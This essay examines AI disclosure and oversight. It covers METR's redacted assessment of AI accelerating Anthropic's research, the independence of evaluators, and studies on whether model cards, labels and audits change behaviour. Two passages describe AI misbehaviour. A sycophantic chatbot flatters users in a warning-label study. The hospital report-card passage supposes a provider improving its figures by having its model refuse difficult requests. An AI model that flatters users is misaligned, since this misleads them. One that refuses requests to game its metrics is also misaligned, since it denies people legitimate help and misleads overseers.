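Between August and October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reviewed Anthropic's report and did its own investigation. The answer matters because Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance.

*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in the public version of its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the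 private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic itself thought it might have crossed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

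For its separate investigation, METR drew on internal data about test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores for unreleased models were especially useful, together with the date on which most staff could first use each one. METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its review told the public several things that the August report had not:

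- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
- AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and faster growth in training compute did not explain it.
- METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.
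- Anthropic's models may have reached the warning threshold by July.

METR's main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, is less firm than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

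Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the result was limited to well-specified tasks.

Readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious bottleneck but can't examine its reasons. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

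Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had explained that some safety information could help malicious people, and that details of compute and training were commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about it. These are plausible reasons for withholding training data from a report about research speed, but they don't explain why the public version of the August report left out Anthropic's own doubt about the factor of two, from which competitors would have learned very little.

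Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations and that its own and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about it, so outsiders can't assume that it all supports the same conclusion. Redaction on this scale is unusual for METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full November report, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge the evidence without making it public.

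### Audit cards

A reader can't judge a check without knowing how it came about. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluators report six features of their work and, throughout, justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The information can go on a separate card or into an existing system card. METR's assessment of Anthropic might be described like this:

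| Feature | What to report | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | METR staff equal to two and a half full-time people |
| What | Scope, purpose, and when the findings will lapse | How far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research as of October 2026 |
| How | Methods, and how to interpret the results | Trends in test scores, internal records and about 15 interviews |
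| Access | Access to the system, time and other resources | Data on unreleased models but not the models; eleven weeks; Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Integrity | How the evaluator was chosen and paid | No fee; free use of Anthropic's models |
| Review | Independent review, corrections, contact details and a plain summary | A public summary, with most of the key evidence redacted |

None of the six headings specifically covers the evaluator's right to publish. It would fit under "integrity", but the November case suggests that it should have its own line, because the redactions affected what readers could learn more than anything else on the card did.

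Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Reports did fairly well on describing what was evaluated (1.25 on average) and how (1.15), but poorly on access (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Only three reports, all developers' own reports from Cohere and Google, included any information about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The other 17 scored zero on this, including all the reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

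The scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so an evaluator could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why. A zero for integrity therefore means that readers had no way to rule out a conflict of interest, not that there was evidence of one.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and an AI company. They call for new ways to pay for audits but haven't settled on one.

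METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment. It can afford this because it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research, another evaluator, holds that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes its policy for managing the conflicts of interest that payment can create. Donations won't pay for regular audits of every large provider, so fees of some kind seem unavoidable.

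Even an unpaid evaluator may not be fully independent. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR can do this kind of work only while AI companies give it access, and it also uses free access to their models in its other research.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have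 to withdraw from the audit.

The point about authority is hard to answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic did so by choice, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about social ties is weaker when applied to what METR has published, since METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and, in November, questioned how the company had described the acceleration. But readers can't tell from those criticisms whether friendlier relations led METR to leave anything out.

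Control over publication may matter as much as money. Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that companies can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. In its work at Anthropic, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

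Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other people can evaluate the evaluators. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can pick the friendly one. METR's November assessment falls well short of this standard, though more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

A second evaluator with the same access as the first could partly check a disclosure by repeating the analysis and saying whether it reached the same conclusion, without revealing anything confidential. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic could ask other evaluators, since it is already working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

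## Do disclosures change what people and companies do?

Disclosures can change which AI models people choose and how much they trust them, and public audits have pushed some companies to improve their products. But nobody appears to have shown that a provider's own disclosure reduced the harm its model causes.

A disclosure could work in four ways. For the phone company's assistant, they would look like this:

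| Route | What would have to happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose better | The phone company picks the model that cancels the wrong plan least often | Experiments and download counts |
| Buyers demand more | It won't sign a contract until the provider reports that failure rate and lowers it | Interviews |
| Providers improve because people are watching | The provider fixes the failures before it has to publish them | A small lab study and public audits |
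| Regulators act | The state investigates a published figure that doesn't match customers' complaints | Individual cases |

### Model cards and downloads

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested whether a detailed model card leads more people to download a model. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Each of the 42 had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

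The team posted 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's removes the effect of anything that influenced both, such as a quiet week.

In the first batch, the new cards made no visible difference. Downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the others. In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Weighting the batches by size gives an average rise of about 12%, but nearly all of that rise comes from 16 models.

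Liang and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation seems weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were online over the same holiday. The difference between the batches is at least as likely to be due to chance.

Even a solid rise in downloads wouldn't show that model cards help people choose better. An honest card should deter people whose tasks the model can't do, so it could help people choose well while reducing the model's downloads.

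Larger studies can't show cause and effect either. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that among the site's 15,000 most popular models, those with better documentation tended to be more popular. But the developers of a popular model also have more reason to document it well. *Learning From the Best* (2026) relates popularity to the length of a model card and whether it contains links or code. The paper acknowledges that these measures can't distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains the model's limitations.

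### Choosing between good and bad models

Researchers need to know which models are good to find out whether disclosure improves people's choices. Erlei and colleagues therefore invented the models in their market experiment. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems.

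Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. The researchers assumed from earlier work that people alone would be right about 55% of the time. A third of the poor systems still had high accuracy scores, just as a model can do well on a benchmark but fail with real customers.

Suppose six of the ten systems are poor. Somebody who picks one at random can expect to be right

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

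of the time, and would do better alone. Somebody who sees the accuracy scores can rule out four of the poor systems. Four of the remaining six are good, so the expected success rate rises to

4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15% = 65%

and delegating becomes the better choice. If nine of the ten are poor, the scores leave one good system among four, and the expected rate is only 34%.

Participants used the scores to pick better systems, but the scores didn't change how often they delegated. The scores helped least when nine systems were poor, and participants also became worse at using them as the number of poor systems grew. People therefore seem better at using a disclosure to choose between AI systems than to decide whether to use one at all. For example, a phone company could compare two AI assistants' failure rates and choose the one that fails less often, but overlook that its human staff make fewer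 mistakes than either.

### What readers make of a card

Participants in that experiment saw one or two simple scores, but most model cards are much harder to read. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed a standard card to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand it or know what to do with it.

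The researchers then built an interactive card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answers and see how well it did on different groups of examples. Twenty analysts with no formal training in machine learning tried both cards in hour-long interviews. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of information overload.

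The analysts were giving opinions about a prototype the interviewers had just demonstrated. Crisan and colleagues didn't ask them to choose between a suitable model and an unsuitable one, so the interviews can't show that the interactive card leads to better decisions. The idea is still promising for business buyers, who could type in their own customers' requests.

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people about short labels based on the EU's energy labels. The labels use colour to rate a model's accuracy, robustness, speed and power use. Interviewees found them quicker to use than model cards, research papers or blog posts, but many misunderstood them. One thought a good robustness score meant that the model seldom made things up, but the score measured how well the model coped with deliberately altered images.

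The interviews also give a little evidence on whether disclosure makes buyers demand more. After seeing the labels, interviewees mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, and they seemed more concerned about resources than when they had talked about AI in general. A label can therefore influence what buyers ask for, but it may draw their attention away from what it omits. If a label rated speed and energy but not wrong cancellations, the phone company might negotiate over speed and energy and overlook wrong cancellations. Nobody seems to have counted how many businesses have rejected a model or changed a contract because of a disclosure.

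### Does transparency build trust?

Studies of labels have had mixed results. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, most with a traffic-light trustworthiness rating. Participants trusted products with better ratings more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, also concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness, based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to trust, increasing it only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal.

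Participants in Pfeuffer's experiment rated products without a label about the same as products with the middle rating, even though Pfeuffer had explained the labels beforehand. This is evidence against a key assumption of the unravelling argument, that buyers will suspect a silent seller of hiding something. If people treat a missing label as an average rating, a provider whose model would get a red light is better off without one.

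Pfeuffer also paired the ratings with the products at random, so a green light gave no information about the fridge it appeared with. Participants could not know this and trusted the green-rated products more, so a false label could presumably raise trust just as well as a true one.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, so that people trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she pointed out that transparency destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception, and that people place trust well when they can question and check what others tell them. Suppose one AI assistant handles 95% of requests correctly and another handles 60%. A disclosure that makes customers trust both assistants more also leads more people to rely on the worse one. By O'Neill's standard, a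 good disclosure would lower trust in the second assistant.

But lowering trust may not be enough to protect people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some saw no label, some a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, with or without an explanation of how this might affect them.

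The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on people's views of the chatbot. The two warnings lowered moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw a warning did, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. But the warnings did little to reduce the influence of the chatbot's advice. Measuring only trust would have made them look more useful than they were. The phone company would probably prevent more mistakes by asking customers to confirm each cancellation than by telling them the assistant can be wrong.

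### Do providers improve because people are watching?

Having to write a disclosure might make developers notice problems in their own model. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) tested DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside a developer's code and points out empty ones. They gave 16 data scientists, half of whom used DocML, an incomplete card with three errors. The participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the documentation, and another 20 to develop a new model and update the card.

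Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, for example that the model used race as an input, and none of the eight people in the other group did. But DocML didn't help people correct the model card. Its users fixed 9 of a possible 24 errors, and the other group fixed 10. With groups this small, even the difference on ethics could be due to chance. Bhat and colleagues say that a lab study can't test this kind of prompting well, because the researchers had just reminded everyone what a model card should contain. The experiment also measured only what people wrote, and a developer can write that a model uses race without considering whether it should.

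The best evidence that publicity changes AI products comes from outsiders' tests. Crisan and colleagues cite research showing that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. In the best-known case, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' systems that identify people's gender from photographs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems, all three made fewer mistakes, and they had improved most for darker-skinned women, whom they had misidentified most often.

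Those audits named the companies and gave comparable figures for a fault that the companies could fix. Providers' own disclosures rarely do all of this. Companies can also fix faults without public pressure. After a private report, OpenAI fixed a weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Companies disclose more when pressed, as they did when first asked to submit reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But the Index counts what companies publish, so it can't show whether any of them improved a model as a result.

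Regulators can also use disclosures that few customers read. OpenAI's public assurances about its experiments are central to California's lawsuit, but the state began investigating because of the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that disclosures can help regulators build a case, but not that they alert regulators to danger.

### Restaurants, hospitals and food

Economists have studied disclosure in other industries for much longer, and Erlei and colleagues conclude from that research that well-designed rules generally help. For example, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene in 1998, which restaurants display where customers can see them. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

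The last result has not held up. In 2019, Daniel Ho and two colleagues showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. The grades may still have changed how people chose restaurants, but that doesn't mean fewer people got sick.

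Hospital report cards, which publish results such as death rates, influenced both patients and hospitals. They also encouraged some hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients, since treating healthier ones improves the figures. An AI provider could similarly improve its figures by making its model refuse difficult requests. For example, a phone company's assistant would cancel the right plan in a larger share of the cases it handled if it turned away everyone with an unusual contract.

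When nutrition labelling is voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to label it and makers of unhealthy food often don't. Erlei and colleagues report that compulsory labels shift demand because they also show which foods are unhealthy. Labels may affect manufacturers more than shoppers. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced people's energy intake by about 7% and the artificial trans fat in products by about 64%. Some governments were also restricting trans fat, so labelling may not have caused all of that reduction.

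A restaurant grade has several advantages that AI disclosures usually lack. A health inspector decides the grade, the restaurant has to display it, and diners see it when they are choosing where to eat. They can easily go next door, and the owner knows how to earn a better grade. An AI provider writes its own system card, and the phone company's customers will probably never see it. They also can't choose a different model without changing phone companies.

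### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues use research on other industries to explain why rules on AI training data may achieve little. They describe three gaps, each based on a mistaken assumption about what disclosure does.

The specification gap is the gap between what a policy aims to do and the information it requires providers to disclose. A novelist who wants to know whether a provider trained a model on her book needs a way to search the training data, but no current policy requires providers to offer one. A policy can also require the wrong information. Lawmakers may want details of training data to prevent bias, but a developer can train a fair model on unbalanced data by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and balanced data doesn't guarantee a fair model.

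The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure rule requires and what happens to companies that ignore it. Many people propose "nutrition labels" for AI, but Shen and colleagues show that food labels themselves are rarely checked in the United States. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes sue instead. POM Wonderful, a juice maker whose own health claims regulators were investigating at the time, sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about pomegranate juice.

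Training data is hard to check from a model's outputs, because a model can learn from a book without ever repeating it and can also reproduce passages that were not in its training data. Providers also have little reason to be specific, because a copyright lawsuit could cost far more than any penalty for a vague summary of the data.

Companies can comply with a disclosure rule without anyone behaving differently, a problem known as the impact gap. For a disclosure to change behavior, people must first understand it. American home buyers can face 50 disclosure forms, which do little to stop predatory lending. People also need a better option, but most providers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects may have no alternative. Finally, companies must respond as lawmakers intended. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame,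 more products listed it, because a manufacturer is less likely to get into trouble for declaring too much than too little. Google took a similarly safe approach in its statement under California's training-data law, AB 2013, writing, "Datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright".

Shen and colleagues argue mainly by analogy and don't measure the effect of any AI disclosure. Their analysis also covers only training data. Outsiders can check a published failure rate by testing the model themselves, so the enforcement gap should be narrower for claims about performance. Shen and colleagues recommend giving each rule one clear aim, standardising the format, and writing disclosures that journalists, researchers and non-profit groups can interpret for everyone else. These remedies seem sensible for disclosures about both training data and performance. The last is the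 most practical, because one reporter who finds a serious omission in a 200-page card can inform thousands of people who would never open it.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more fundamental objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people who can see inside a system don't necessarily understand it, and that those who do may have no power to change it. A company can also hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. They recommend examining the people, organisations and technology around a system as well as its inner workings. In the phone company's case, a customer could read every line of the assistant's code without finding out who approved its use or how to get a cancelled number back. This is a strong argument against relying on published technical details to create accountability. It applies less to a disclosure that gives failure rates and names the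 person who handles complaints.

### The missing evidence on harm

Most of the AI studies measure what people choose, download, write or say they trust. A few measure outcomes closer to harm. Erlei and colleagues counted wrong decisions, but in a simulated market where participants earned only ten pence for each correct answer. The warning-label experiment measured how much the chatbot influenced people's views, and the audits of photo-analysis systems measured errors, but neither tracked what happened to people afterwards. No published study appears to have tested whether a model card or system card reduced injuries, financial losses or unfair decisions in real use.

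Such a study would be feasible for everyday harms. A provider could send a random half of its business customers a plain report of the model's most common failures, and give the other half only the usual system card. If the first group's assistants then made fewer wrong cancellations per thousand requests, the report would probably be the reason. Hugging Face could also repeat the experiment by Liang and colleagues with thousands of models and ask users whether the model they downloaded did what they needed.

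Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure whether disclosure makes them less likely. Even if disclosure halved the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would have to wait centuries to see the difference. They would have to study earlier steps instead, such as how often companies delay a release or strengthen a safeguard after an outsider challenges their published evidence.
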